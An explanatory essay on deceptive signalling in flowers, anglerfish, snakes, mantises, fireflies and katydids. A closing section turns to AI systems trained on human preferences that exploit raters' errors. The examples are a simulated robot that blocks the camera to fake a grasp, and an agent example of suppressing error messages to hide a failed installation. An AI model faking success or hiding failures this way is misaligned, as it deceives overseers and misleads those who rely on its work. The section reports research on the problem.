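In *The phylogenetic history of the Gorteria diffusa radiation* (2022), Boris Delahaie and colleagues concluded that sexual deception evolved at least twice from non-deceptive flowers, probably as the flowers gained one trait after another. On their family tree of the daisy's forms, the fly-like colour came first, before the living forms diverged. The University of Cambridge's *This deceptive daisy remixed its genes to make fake lady flies* puts placement next and texture last. The order of these two seems less certain than the early origin of the colour, since a weakly deceptive form can lack either one.

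Kellenberger, Delahaie and colleagues (2026), in *Genome Assemblies of the Daisy Gorteria diffusa Elucidate the Molecular-Genomic Basis*, assembled the genomes of Springbok, Naries and the weakly deceptive form Okiep. Full deception arose twice, once in the lineage that includes Springbok and once in the lineage of Nieuw, a form that grows much further south. Naries belongs to the first lineage, among three strongly deceptive forms. Its ancestors had papillae and separate spots, both of which it lost, so its simple ring evolved after the deception did.

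Naries also has a genome about a third smaller than those of its deceptive relatives. Much of the missing DNA consists of retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves elsewhere in the genome. Naries has fewer retrotransposons of nearly every age, including some that must predate the forms' divergence, so it probably lost them recently. Some of the missing pieces lie in or beside genes whose activity differs between Springbok's spotted and plain petals. Kellenberger and colleagues suggest that the deletions may have removed the papillae and changed the placement of the spots.

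This is possible, but the evidence is weak so far. The two affected genes they name are involved in pigmentation, which Naries has kept. Genome size was also not significantly related to the strength of deception across 11 forms. The shrinking genome and the loss of the false flies may have happened in the same lineage without one causing the other.

Naries is a poor stand-in for the flower from which deception evolved. A difference between Springbok and Naries may reflect something Naries lost, even something unrelated to deception. Naries may also have kept some of the genetic changes that its deceptive ancestors gained. If so, a comparison with Springbok would miss those changes, because both forms would have them.

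The main results of the 2023 study are mostly unaffected by this problem, because the iron measurements came from different parts of Springbok petals and the test in thale cress didn't involve Naries. The inactivity of *GdEXPA7* in Naries still shows that the gene's activity is associated with papillae, but it doesn't show that the gene was inactive in petals before deception evolved. A better baseline would be a form with no deceptive ancestors, or a closely related species.

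The same caution applies to behaviour. The Cambridge page has films of a male that tries to mate on Springbok for about 20 seconds and one that feeds on Naries for about 9 seconds. Even if many flies behaved this way, the difference wouldn't measure what the first deceptive daisies gained over their ancestors.

The loss in Naries also makes the history of the other forms harder to infer. If false flies are much easier to lose than to gain, some weakly deceptive forms may have descended from fully deceptive ones. Like *C. robinsonii*, these forms show that partial deception can work, but not whether the lineage was becoming more or less deceptive.

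### Why a flower might stay partway

If every addition attracts more males, one might expect all the forms to have become fully deceptive. Regional differences in male flies' tastes probably don't explain why they haven't. De Jager and Ellis (2013), in *The influence of pollinator phylogeography and mate preference on floral divergence*, presented deceptive forms to males from genetically distinct groups and found similar preferences across the groups.

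Losing females may be part of the explanation. Suppose a flower head receives ten visits from females and ten from males. If each female carries away one unit of pollen and each male three, the total is 40 units. If white highlights put off four females and attract two more males, the total rises to 42. But if males carry only 1.5 units each, the same change lowers the total from 25 to 24. These invented figures show that a feature can help in one place and harm in another, depending on how many flies of each sex are present and how much pollen they carry.

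De Jager found that the more deceptive a floral form was, the more it interfered with males' search for real females. Males seemed to learn to resist only the most deceptive forms, so a weakly deceptive flower may gain some extra visits from males without their learning to avoid it.

Nectar makes partial deception safer for the daisy. A fly that isn't fooled by the false female can still feed and carry pollen, so the plant can survive with a poor imitation or, like Naries, with none. *C. robinsonii* depends more on its scent, since its sugar attracts almost no pollinators without it. But the orchid doesn't need a convincing false female either, because the clubs attract the male and the food brings him to the pollen. In both plants an incomplete deception is useful because feeding completes the pollination, whereas a bee orchid without nectar can't rely on feeding.

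## Anglerfish and other lures aimed at hungry prey

*Aggressive mimicry* is a predator's use of a false signal to draw prey within reach, and the signal often suggests food. To a small hunter, a small thing that moves or glows is usually something to eat. Animals must have approached such things long before any predator could exploit the response, and they would go hungry if they stopped. It is less clear how closely a lure has to resemble a particular kind of food. The best-known lures, those of deep-sea anglerfish, don't help much to answer this because biologists have rarely seen the fish alive.

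### A fin spine that works as a fishing rod

Anglerfishes live on coral reefs, on continental shelves and in the deep sea. Maile, Smith and Davis (2025), in *A total-evidence phylogenetic approach to understanding the evolution*, report more than 400 species. The first spine of the dorsal fin, which in most fish helps support the fin along the back, sits on an anglerfish's head and works as a fishing rod. According to *Histocompatibility and Reproduction*, the rod in deep-sea species is called the *illicium*, from a Latin word meaning "to entice", and its tip is called the *esca*, Latin for "bait".

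Some baits look like a particular kind of animal. In 1978 Theodore Pietsch and David Grobecker described a frogfish, one of the shallow-water anglerfishes, whose bait resembles a small fish. Other species wiggle baits that look like shrimps or worms, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Anglerfish Are Known for Their Built-in Fishing Rods*. The deep-sea species mostly have baits that resemble nothing in particular, at least to a person. These baits range from a straight rod with a ball on the end to elaborate structures with many frills of flesh, according to the marine biologist Tracey Sutton, quoted in *Inside the extremely bizarre sex lives of anglerfish* (Brown, 2026).

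The frogfish's bait is probably mimicry, since a general tendency to approach small moving objects wouldn't explain why the bait looks so much like a fish. But the resemblance alone doesn't show that the bait must look like a fish to attract prey. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same prey a fish-shaped bait and a plain blob that moved the same way.

### How the lures changed

In March 2026 Alex Maile and Matthew Davis published a history of these lures. According to Brown, they examined 118 museum specimens from more than 100 species. They mapped lure types onto a family tree and used fossils to date the changes. Lynch (2026) summarises the results in *Research traces evolution of anglerfishes' famed fishing-rod lures*. The first lure appeared about 72 million years ago, in the common ancestor of living anglerfishes, and attracted prey only by moving. Glowing lures appeared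 in deep-sea groups between 34 and 23 million years ago. Lures that release chemicals seem to have evolved twice, in batfishes about 49 million years ago and in frogfishes about 5 million years ago.

Batfishes keep the lure inside the skull and slide it in and out. Videos show them pushing it out and releasing chemicals towards the sand, where clams, mussels and worms live. They then clear the sand away with the snout or a jet of water. X-rays show batfishes full of hard-shelled invertebrates, but they don't show that the chemicals helped to catch them. Frogfishes release chemicals into a current and ambush the animals that follow the trail.

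The date when chemical luring began in frogfishes is also uncertain, because a chemical lure is easy to overlook in a preserved specimen. Maile thinks chemical luring is probably more widespread among frogfishes than biologists know. If so, it may have begun well before 5 million years ago.

### Whether the light also attracts mates

Most female deep-sea anglerfish carry luminous bacteria in their lures. Biologists have assumed since 1878 that the light attracts prey. Maile and Davis propose that it also attracts males, which are much smaller than females and have to find one in the dark. In some species the male bites the female, fuses permanently with her body and lives off her. Males have large noses and relatively large eyes. Females can cover and uncover the light, so they may be able to produce patterns that males recognise.

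The main evidence is that anglerfishes with glowing lures split into new species faster than those without. This could happen if males respond only to the light of their own kind, because populations whose lights had become different would then stop interbreeding. Maile points to a similar pattern in other deep-sea fishes that seem to use light to communicate with their own species, such as lanternfishes, which have light organs arranged in patterns on the body. *Species-specific bioluminescence facilitates speciation in the deep sea* counts 252 species of lanternfishes, compared with six in the most closely related family.

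This evidence is indirect. According to Davis, the anglerfish's glowing lure evolved once, as the fish moved into open water. The many species that inherited it therefore don't count as separate confirmations, and the new habitat, or anything else that changed at about that time, could explain the faster speciation. Lanternfishes are a separate case, but they also live in the open ocean.

The anatomy is ambiguous too. Males usually have no lure, as one would expect if females use it to attract them, but a male that lives off a female also doesn't need bait to catch food. His large nose suggests that he may find her partly by smell.

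Watching live anglerfish would settle more than further comparisons would, but it is extremely difficult. Davis told Brown that an expedition can spend $100,000 a day and catch perhaps one of these fishes in 24 hours. When a black seadevil (*Melanocetus johnsonii*) swam up towards the surface off the Canary Islands in January 2025, it was only the second time anyone had recorded the species alive (Bittel, 2025, *Scientists capture extremely rare footage of a black seadevil*).

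There is little direct evidence about prey either. *Scientists Finally Know How This Deep-Sea Monster Eats* (Cara, 2026) describes the first recording of a deep-sea anglerfish feeding under fairly realistic conditions. In 2021, the marine researcher Eva Paulus and colleagues caught a female black seadevil and put her in a shipboard aquarium kept at 4°C and filled with water from about 490 metres down. The camera lights probably blinded her. When the team pushed a dead lanternfish up to her mouth, she thrust out her upper jaw and sucked it in. Because the researchers brought the food to her, the recording doesn't show how she attracts prey.

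If the light does attract males, the same signal deceives prey and correctly guides mates. It could have begun to attract males as a sensory trap, if the first males to approach it were looking for food. This is conjecture, but it would resemble the history that Macías Garcia and Ramirez proposed for the yellow tail bands of Mexican fish.

### Why deep-sea animals approach a glow

A steady glow in the deep sea is a fairly reliable sign of food, so an animal has good reason to investigate it. Tanet, Martini and colleagues (2020), in *Bacterial bioluminescence*, review evidence that much of the debris sinking through the ocean shines because luminous bacteria grow on it. In one study, 70 per cent of the debris samples collected in traps gave off light. Many of these bacteria glow only when densely packed, which happens when they have plenty to eat. Their glow is continuous, whereas most luminous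 animals flash.

The anglerfish's light also comes from bacteria, so it is much the same as the glow that marks a patch of food. But the anglerfish's bacteria live on nutrients that the fish supplies, and an animal that approaches the light finds no food. A female that covers and uncovers her light may make the glow less steady, and nobody knows which version prey usually see.

Margarita Zarubin and colleagues tested how marine animals respond to glowing bacteria in *Bacterial bioluminescence as a lure for marine zooplankton and fish* (2012). They put a bag of luminous bacteria at one end of a seawater tank and a bag of mutants that couldn't glow at the other. Yong reports in *Ocean bacteria glow to turn themselves into bait* (2011) that within 15 minutes most of the small drifting animals in the tank had gathered around the glowing bag. The mutants served as a control, making it unlikely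 that the animals were just following the smell of bacteria.

Practical Fishkeeping's *Glowing bacteria is just waiting to be eaten* reports that the light attracted mysids and decapods, both shrimp-like crustaceans, but had no significant effect on copepods. In a separate test in the sea at night, most of the animals that came to the light were crustaceans with compound eyes. Copepods have much simpler eyes, which may be why the light didn't attract them.

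An animal that feeds on the bacteria takes a risk, because it begins to glow. In *Eat, glow and die*, Zarubin reports that brine shrimps glowed after swimming for ten seconds in a culture of the bacteria, and still gave off 16 per cent of their initial light two hours later. The researchers then offered shrimps to cardinalfish, small reef fish that hunt at night, in a dark tank with an infrared camera. Three fish each completed four runs, and each run offered ten glowing shrimps for two and a half minutes and ten dark shrimps for another two and a half. The fish readily ate the glowing shrimps but caught a dark one only occasionally, when it drifted straight towards a fish's head. Tanet and colleagues give the difference as eightfold.

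The bacteria survive in the fish's gut, where food is plentiful, and the fish later spreads them in its droppings. Their glow therefore works as a lure, even though it does lead the animals that first approach it to food.

The two experiments support the explanation of the anglerfish's light to different degrees. The tank test shows that some animals approach a glow. The feeding test mainly shows that fish catch what they can see, since the cardinalfish can't detect prey in complete darkness. It doesn't show that the fish would prefer a glowing shrimp to a dark one if both were visible. The cardinalfish also lives on shallow reefs. Tanet and colleagues knew of no other study that had measured how light affects the amount predators eat. In 1995, however, Michael Land and colleagues showed in the laboratory that amphipods, another group of crustaceans, swim towards a blue light.

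Natural selection may favor prey that keep approaching glowing objects, even though approaching an anglerfish can be fatal, because deep water is poor in food and anglerfish seem to be rare there. As an invented example, suppose a meal is worth 1 unit to an animal, being eaten is a loss of 1,000 units, and every glow is either food or a lure. The animal gains on average by approaching as long as fewer than one glow in 1,001 is a lure. If food is so scarce that a meal is worth 10 units, that threshold rises to one in 101.

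### A tail that moves at the speed of prey

Snakes that lure prey with their tails are easier to study than deep-sea fish. Observers once saw a lizard grab the tail of a green pit viper, which then struck and swallowed the lizard. The Australian death adder (*Acanthophis antarcticus*) sometimes moves its tail in slow ripples and sometimes thrashes it rapidly. The thrashing looks nothing like a worm, although biologists often describe the tails of luring snakes as worm-like.

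Nelson, Garnett and Evans (2010), in *Receiver psychology and the design of the deceptive caudal luring signal*, tested how the Jacky dragon, a lizard that is natural prey for death adders, responds to the snake's luring tail movements. They animated a death adder, copying the tail movements frame by frame from videos of real snakes, and showed it on a monitor to 31 wild-caught male lizards. The tail moved slowly, moved fast or stayed still, and the snake lay on pale sand, on leaf litter, or on litter with leaves scattered over its body. Each lizard saw all nine combinations twice. In the moving versions, the snake lay still for two minutes, lured for two minutes and then lay still for another minute.

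On sand, lizards were significantly more likely to rush and lunge at the slow tail than at the still one (*P* = 0.024). The result for the fast tail was similar but just missed significance (*P* = 0.052). On leaf litter, with or without leaves over the snake, neither movement drew significantly more attacks than the still tail. A lure that works only in the open would be of limited use to a snake that hunts from hiding. The monitor may partly explain the leaf-litter result, since a brown tail moving over brown leaves could be harder to see on a screen than in life.

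To find out what the tail might resemble, Nelson and colleagues collected 61 insects and other invertebrates from 13 places where Jacky dragons lived, filmed them and measured their speeds. The speeds clustered around two peaks, one slow and one fast, which matched the tail's slow and fast movements. They then showed lizards an animated cricket moving at various speeds, and the lizards attacked it significantly more often at common prey speeds than at rare ones.

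The match helps explain why lizards haven't evolved to ignore the tail. A lizard that ignored anything moving at those speeds would also ignore much of its food. It could learn to look for other signs of a snake, but only if it survived the first times it was fooled.

*Morphology, Reproduction and Diet in Australian and Papuan Death Adders (Acanthophis, Elapidae)* cites studies of a related species, the northern death adder, whose tail lure attracted some kinds and sizes of prey more than others. We would expect this if the lure's effect depends on what each receiver normally hunts.

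Nelson and colleagues think that exploitation of an evolved bias for recognising prey describes the tail better than aggressive mimicry does. They have a good case against the idea that the tail imitates a worm in particular, since it moves at two speeds, each common to many different animals. But a tail that imitated insects in general would also move at the speed of insects. The lizards had hunted in the wild and ate crickets and mealworms twice a week in the laboratory, so they could have learned which speeds usually mean food. Testing lizards raised on food that doesn't move would show whether the preference depends on experience.

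### A mantis that matches no single flower

The juvenile orchid mantis of Southeast Asia (*Hymenopus coronatus*) is white or pink and has flat lobes on its legs that look like petals. It preys on insects looking for nectar, so its lure resembles a flower rather than another animal. According to *Pollinator deception in the orchid mantis* (2014), bees can't distinguish its colour from that of nearby flowers. Australian Geographic's *Mimicking mantis outperforms orchids* reports that the mantis is around 30 per cent better than a real flower at attracting pollinators.

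To find out which features attract insects, O'Hanlon made artificial mantises with clay bodies and plastic leg lobes, painted to match the real insect as a bee would see it. O'Hanlon put them on sticks among shrubs in Malaysia and counted how many insects in an hour turned from their path to hover within about 10 centimetres. In ten trials, the artificial mantises attracted insects at about the same rate as live ones, and bare sticks attracted significantly fewer.

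O'Hanlon then changed the colour, and in 22 trials insects inspected white models more often than brown ones. Another 20 trials compared complete models with ones that had no lobes and ones whose lobes pointed in irregular directions. Neither change made a detectable difference. This is surprising if the mantis attracts insects by looking like a flower, especially as bees have an inborn preference for symmetry.

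The result is evidence against a detailed imitation, but pollinators may still mistake the mantis for a flower. Flowers come in so many shapes that a bee may treat any pale object of the right size as a possible flower. Pollinators also made fewer visits in the shape trials, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Brown was the only colour tested that isn't typical of flowers. Testing a model in a bright colour that local flowers lack would help show whether pollinators respond to flower colours in particular or to any vivid colour.

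Researchers have also not yet identified a specific flower that the orchid mantis copies. Science News' *A corsage that bites* reports that the mantis's colours fall within the range of 13 local flower species, but that O'Hanlon had yet to find a flower it closely resembles. In *Predatory pollinator deception*, O'Hanlon, Holwell and Herberstein compare the mantis to plants that offer no nectar and attract pollinators without imitating any one species. According to Science Friday's *Unraveling The Orchid Mantis Mystery*, O'Hanlon later concluded that there is no compelling evidence that the mantis mimics a specific flower. The leg lobes may instead help to hide it from predators.

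O'Hanlon also suggested why the mantis might differ from a deceptive orchid. A flower often needs to attract a particular kind of pollinator that will go on to visit other flowers of the same species. The mantis only needs an insect it can eat, so closely resembling one kind of flower could reduce its catch by attracting fewer kinds of insect.

Pollinators that avoided the mantis's colour would also miss nectar from many real flowers. Inspecting flowers of that colour probably does them little harm, since the mantis seems to be rare. O'Hanlon needed more than a month to find one in the rainforest.

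## Fireflies that answer the courtship flashes of their prey

Predatory female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* hunt males of other firefly species that are looking for a mate. These males approach a light only if it flashes at the right moment, which differs between species, so a female has to match the timing of the species she is hunting. Anglerfish and orchid mantises, by contrast, can attract many kinds of hungry animal with one lure.

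### The courtship code

In many North American fireflies, the male flies over low vegetation and flashes a pattern typical of his species. A perched female answers with a flash after a set delay. He turns towards her and flashes again, and the exchange continues until he reaches her. A male *Photinus macdermotti*, for example, gives two flashes two seconds apart, and a female of his species answers about one second after the second flash. Flashing slows on cold evenings, so researchers record the temperature along with the delay.

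James Lloyd (1969) listed the features experiments had shown to matter in various species: the length of a flash, the number and rate of flashes in a pattern, and the female's delay in answering. The male can see little else in the dark, so a predator doesn't have to look like a female of his species. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* that a mimic needs to copy only the features the receiver uses to judge the signal.

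### False answers

Naturalists had long known that *Photuris* females eat other fireflies. Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, showed that the females also lure their prey. He was looking for *Photinus* females by imitating the males' flash patterns with a pocket flashlight, and five times *Photuris* females answered.

| *Photinus* prey | Male's pattern | Answer from the *Photuris* female |
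|---|---|---|
| *P. ignitus* | One quick flash | One flash after 5.5 seconds (at 14°C) |
| *P. pyralis* | One flash | A flash after 2.2 seconds (at 21°C) |
| A relative of *P. collustrans* | One flash | A one-second flash after about 1 second |
| A relative of *P. consanguineus* | Two short flashes about 2 seconds apart | One flash about 1 second after the second |
| A relative of *P. consimilis* | Two or three flashes 1.2 to 1.4 seconds apart | Two long flashes about 2 seconds apart, starting after 5 seconds (at about 22°C) |

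Lloyd had failed to find any females of the *P. consimilis* relative or to attract its males with his flashlight. When he copied the *Photuris* female's answer, several males came.

Lloyd watched the female that hunted the *P. consanguineus* relative for half an hour. She answered twelve passing males and attracted all of them at least partway, dimming her flashes as they came nearer. Eight came within a metre, at which point she stopped answering. The last landed about 7 centimetres away, and after a few more flashes Lloyd found her clasping and chewing him. Her light had looked greener and brighter than usual to Lloyd, so the males evidently didn't need the right colour or brightness to start approaching.

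Lloyd didn't identify the species of the *Photuris* females, so he couldn't tell whether a single female could give different answers. In 1975 he reported that individual females vary their answer with the prey's flash pattern. El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt (2009), in *Firefly Femmes Fatales*, credit *Photuris versicolor* with matching four prey species, while Marshall and Hill (2009), in *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid*, put the number at up to eleven.

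### Rules that need no model of the male

A female could do all this with a short list of conditional rules. If two flashes come about two seconds apart, she answers one second after the later flash. If a single quick flash comes on a cool night, she waits more than five seconds. The dimming could be another rule, with her answer getting weaker the brighter his flash looks. None of these rules needs to include what the male is looking for. Selection can add or adjust them because females that follow them eat more males and leave more offspring.

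Lloyd (2018), in *A naturalist's long walk among shadows*, describes experiments that fit this account. He imitated a *P. macdermotti* male that gives his usual pair of flashes once or twice and then switches to single flashes. Females of *P. macdermotti* answered the single flashes as though they had seen both. Females of the predator *Photuris harrannorum* responded with long, jagged flashes after little delay. The predators could apparently answer the usual pattern but not an unexpected change in it.

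Other observations suggest more flexibility. According to El-Hani and colleagues, a *Photuris* female may change the delay, length or brightness of her flashes when a hesitating male starts to leave. She may be using trial and error, or just following one more rule, changing her answer when the male's flashes grow fainter. Lloyd suspected that some females fine-tune their answers during a hunt, but wrote that nobody knew whether they do, or whether they learn from earlier hunts.

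Researchers could test whether a female firefly learns which answer works by using an artificial male that approaches only when she answers after a delay no local species uses. If she came to favour that delay, that would show learning, but not that she has a model of the male, because she could just be repeating what had succeeded. It would be stronger evidence of a model if she used what she had learned in a new way, such as moving in advance to where a certain kind of male usually lands, without having been rewarded for doing so before.

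### Where the false answer came from

*Photuris* females also answer the flashes of their own males, so the false answer may be a courtship reply put to a new use. In 1965 Lloyd guessed that the predators began by hunting species whose signals resembled their own. An ordinary courtship answer would then have attracted some males of the wrong species without any change to the signal. Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022), in *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, argue that such an answer could still attract unselective males today. Closer imitation would evolve only where males are selective.

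Mating changes how a female answers, which is the best evidence for a link with courtship. In 1975 Nelson, Carlson and Copeland reported that unmated *P. versicolor* females answered almost only the pattern of their own males, while mated females answered only the patterns of other species. Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994), in *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*, found a less complete switch. They showed simulated male patterns to females of known age, mating history and experience of flashes. Unmated females preferred their own species' pattern and answered it after a variable delay that averaged one second. After mating, they answered other species' patterns more often, and their delay in answering their own species' pattern also changed.

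This looks like an adjustment to an existing answering system, which would support co-option, but mating might instead switch on a separate system that evolved for hunting.

Vencl and colleagues also doubted that the females match each prey species closely. Individual females answered the same pattern after different delays, and these delays had little in common with those of other fireflies in the area. They suggested that a female's flashing becomes timed to any regular rhythm, which would require one general mechanism instead of a separate rule for each prey species. This is hard to reconcile with the close matches Lloyd found in the field, but he was looking for answers with the right timing, so he could easily have overlooked a *Photuris* female that flashed at the wrong moment.

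At least some hunting answers now differ from courtship replies. Buschman (2013), in *Courtship flash communication in two Photuris fireflies*, recorded females of one form of *P. versicolor* answering their own males with one to five flashes about 0.2 seconds apart. These replies are quite unlike the slow answers in Lloyd's table, but the answers in the table probably came from other *Photuris* species. Maquitico and colleagues provide a better comparison. They saw a single *P. lugubris* female court a male of her own species while also answering passing *Photinus* males, and the two signals were clearly different. If the false answer began as a courtship reply, selection has since modified it in this species.

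In a rival account, the lure began with hunting rather than courtship. *Photuris* females also attack glowing fireflies in the air and steal them from spiders' webs, and unmated females readily ate *Photinus* males that Thomas Eisner and colleagues offered them. Females flash when landing, walking and laying eggs, so a passing male might have mistaken one of these flashes for an answer. But a courtship reply is a more likely origin for the signal, because it already follows a male's flash after a delay. Even so, the habit of eating fireflies may well be older than the lure. Comparing courtship and hunting answers across a family tree of *Photuris*, including species that seem not to hunt, would help establish the order in which these behaviours evolved.

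Some *Photuris* males flash the pattern of the species their females prey on, then switch to their own pattern once they get an answer. Lloyd thought they were looking for hunting females to mate with. Jonathan Copeland objected that females stop responding to males of their own species after mating. However, in 2023 Maquitico's team saw five males mating with hunting *P. lugubris* females. One of the females dropped a partly eaten male to mate.

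### How often the lure catches a male

Maquitico and colleagues (2024) measured how well *P. lugubris* hunts *Photinus palaciosi*, a firefly of the Mexican mountains whose males flash in unison. They made 92 observations, each of one female during one night. The female exchanged signals with at least one *Photinus* male in 83 of them, but the researchers saw only nine captures, so the females were evidently much better at attracting males than at catching them. Females that exchanged more signals also drew more males to within 5 centimetres, the distance at which they usually attack (*r* = 0.65).

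Because one observation could include several males, each male's chance of being caught was probably below 10 per cent. Lloyd had earlier recorded capture rates of 4, 9, 20 and 54 per cent for *P. versicolor* hunting four species, two of them *Photinus* and two *Photuris*. He didn't explain the variation. He also described a female of another species, *Photuris carrorum*, that answered 25 males before she caught one.

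Lack of appetite doesn't explain the low rate in Mexico. When the team kept 16 *P. lugubris* females overnight in small containers, each with one *Photinus* male, 15 attacked the male and 13 ate him. In the forest, males often hovered within a metre of a female for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer. Males that landed often approached slowly and generally dropped several centimetres when the female moved towards them. The researchers thought that males seemed to approach females of their own species more directly.

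The predators pressed their lanterns against the leaf, which hides some of the light and may disguise how much larger they are than *Photinus* females. They usually turned the light off before attacking.

All nine captures came on a female's first attack of the night, although some females attacked up to six times. Maquitico and colleagues suggest that some females may be better hunters, but they couldn't check because they hadn't marked the females. Males near a failed attack may also have become warier.

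The males' hesitation could be an evolved defence. Researchers could test this because *P. palaciosi* also lives in places without *Photuris*. If males there fly straight to a false answer, the hesitation at this site is probably a response to the predator.

### What each side stands to lose

Selection should act more strongly on prey than on their predators, because the prey can die in an encounter where the predator risks only a meal. Biologists call this the life–dinner principle, and it might explain why most *Photuris* hunts fail.

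A *Photinus* male is an unusually valuable meal, however, because he contains defensive steroids called lucibufagins, which fireflies make from cholesterol, according to *The Source of Firefly Chemical Defenses*. In 1997 Eisner and colleagues showed that *Photuris* females take these steroids from their prey and store them. The steroids protect the females from spiders and their eggs from insects. *Photuris* seems to get nearly all its supply this way, although Silent Sparks' *Poisonous Attractions* notes that Eisner's team found tiny amounts in some laboratory-reared fireflies that had never had access to *Photinus*. Lloyd thought successful hunting might increase a female's reproduction enough to make the contest somewhat less unequal.

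A male could avoid being lured by ignoring every answer, but then he would never mate. El-Hani and colleagues report that Lloyd followed 199 *Photinus* males for a total of 10.9 miles. The males flashed 7,988 patterns and received answers from two females of their own species and 11 *Photuris*. Only about 15 per cent of the answers were genuine, though the numbers are small.

Whether a male should approach such an answer depends on how likely he is to be caught. Suppose that death would deprive him of one future mating on average, which is plausible because Lloyd's figures suggest that a male needs more than seven nights to find a mate. By the threshold rule for harmful mistakes, he gains by approaching as long as *Photuris* females catch fewer than about 18 per cent of the males they lure. He should approach if they catch 10 per cent, but not if they catch 54 per cent. Hovering and hesitating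 make capture less likely, which may be what makes responding worthwhile.

A male that flashed less often would be safer from *Photuris* but less attractive to females of its own species. The biologist Sara Lewis and her team put out electronic fireflies and found that more frequent flashes attracted more *Photuris*. Live Science's *Firefly's Flash Can Bring Sex or Death* explains that females prefer males with showier flashes.

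Males of *P. macdermotti* reduce the risk by landing several centimetres short of an answering light and walking the rest of the way, flashing at longer, irregular intervals. Rivals may exploit this caution. When several males gather near a female, one sometimes inserts an extra flash into another's pattern, as hunting *Photuris* females also do. The female then usually doesn't answer. In Lloyd's interpretation, the extra flash also makes the other males respond as if a predator were there, and they may give up.

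In *Firefly Semiosystematics and Predation*, Lloyd proposed that defences against *Photuris* may be among the main features of firefly signals. Some *Photinus* species are active at dusk, before *Photuris* starts flying. *Photinus indictus* no longer produces light and finds mates by day using scent. Both traits would help males avoid the predators, but they may have evolved for other reasons. Lloyd also wondered why *Photinus* signals look so simple if an arms race produced them.

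### A katydid that answers cicadas

*Photuris* and its prey are related, so the predator may have inherited much of the code it exploits. The spotted predatory katydid (*Chlorobalius leucoviridis*) of inland Australia had no such advantage, because it is a relative of crickets and lures male cicadas, which belong to a different order.

The song of these male cicadas contains a cue that a receptive female answers by flicking her wings. The flick makes a click about a millisecond long with no distinctive structure, so the male has to recognise it by its timing. In the few species that Marshall and Hill measured, the click came 29 to 68 milliseconds after the cue. They could attract males of many species by snapping their fingers within about a tenth of a second of the cue. The katydid clicks with its forewings, and in one recording from the wild its clicks followed the cue by 58 milliseconds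 on average. It often jerks its body at the same time, which may imitate the movement of the female's wings.

Marshall and Hill observed katydids responding to 26 cicada species, using caged cicadas, recorded songs and one encounter in the wild. For 22 species, most of the katydids' clicks came straight after a cue, and for 18 of those, more than 90 per cent did. The recorded songs came from 11 species that the katydid never meets, ten from New Zealand and one from the United States. The katydids clicked mostly in the right place for ten of these 11 species.

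Some songs had so many cues that the katydids could easily click correctly by chance. In one, 33 of the 36 sounds were cues, so chance could explain 19 correct clicks out of 20. But the katydids did significantly better than chance in nine of the ten songs that allowed a statistical test.

The katydids can do this because most of these cicadas use a similar cue, a fairly short sound that ends abruptly. The features that identify the species are probably elsewhere in the song. A katydid that clicks after any such sound will usually be right, even if it has never heard the species and has no separate rule for it. The katydids' mistakes also suggest a general rule. After loud noise, they clicked in response to coins and keyboard taps. When they responded to a New Zealand cicada, *Kikihia scutellaris*, 24 of their 25 clicks were misplaced.

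In the tests with recordings, no male cicada could approach the katydids, so the tests show only that the katydids timed their clicks well. In captivity, male cicadas of six Australian species responded to the katydids, which caught and ate some of them. In the wild, Marshall and Hill saw only one male approach, and he flew off when about 30 centimetres away.

The katydid's click probably didn't evolve from its own courtship, at least not recently. Males sing mainly at night, their song has no obvious cue for a female to reply, and Marshall and Hill never heard one answer. When they played sharp clicks to two katydids, at least one responded to about half the clicks in each of six trials in the light, but neither responded in six trials in darkness. That pattern makes sense for a hunting signal, because the cicadas sing by day. But some other katydids court by duet, so a distant ancestor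 may have answered its mates with clicks.

*Kobonga oxleyi*, a cicada that lives alongside the katydid, has an obvious cue and a regular rhythm, but Marshall and Hill found its males very hard to attract with finger snaps. A single badly timed snap can make them wary. The researchers suggest predation by the katydid may have favoured this sensitivity. Predation might also favour songs with false cues, which make a katydid click too early but get no answer from a female cicada. This could help explain why many cicadas in the katydid's range have complicated songs. Researchers could test the idea by playing males a click after a false cue and seeing whether they turn away.

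## AI systems that exploit the errors of human raters

People who rate AI outputs often have very little information to judge by, like a male cicada listening for a female's click. They may see only a short video clip, or have only a few minutes to check a long answer, so they rely on features that usually accompany good work. Preference training, in which developers adjust an AI model to produce more of what raters prefer, can strengthen those features without improving the work.

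### A hand in front of the camera

An early example came from research on simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and programs that played video games on people's choices between short clips of their behavior. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

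OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot, which was supposed to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. On a flat screen, a hand that overlaps an object looks much like a hand that holds it. The tendency to misjudge depth in flat pictures is a bias people had long before anyone trained a robot on their choices.

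The raters' approval was enough to produce the trick, because they rewarded clips that looked like a grasp, and blocking the camera's view was presumably easier to discover by chance than a real grasp. The reward model learned which clips raters liked, but nothing in the training required it to represent why they liked them or that they were mistaken.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Raters could then tell real grasps from false ones without becoming more suspicious of both. Few deceived animals can improve their view of a signal in this way.

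### When raters see only part of what happened

The camera hid the gap between the hand and the object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what approval training does in general when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a course of events *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), but the rater sees only a record of it, such as a log file. Different events can leave the same log, so the rater has to guess which of them occurred. If *B*(*s* | log) is the probability the rater gives to *s* after reading the log, the log looks worth

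*V*(log) = Σ *B*(*s* | log) × *G*(*s*)

where the sum covers all the events the rater considers possible. Raters tend to choose the log with the higher *V*. With enough comparisons, training therefore favours whatever behaviour has the highest average *V*, even if its true value is lower.

In one example, an AI agent has installed a driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Suppose the attempt works half the time. Stopping after the driver is worth 1. The whole job is worth 11 if it works and −4 if it visibly fails. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the rater would rather know about it.

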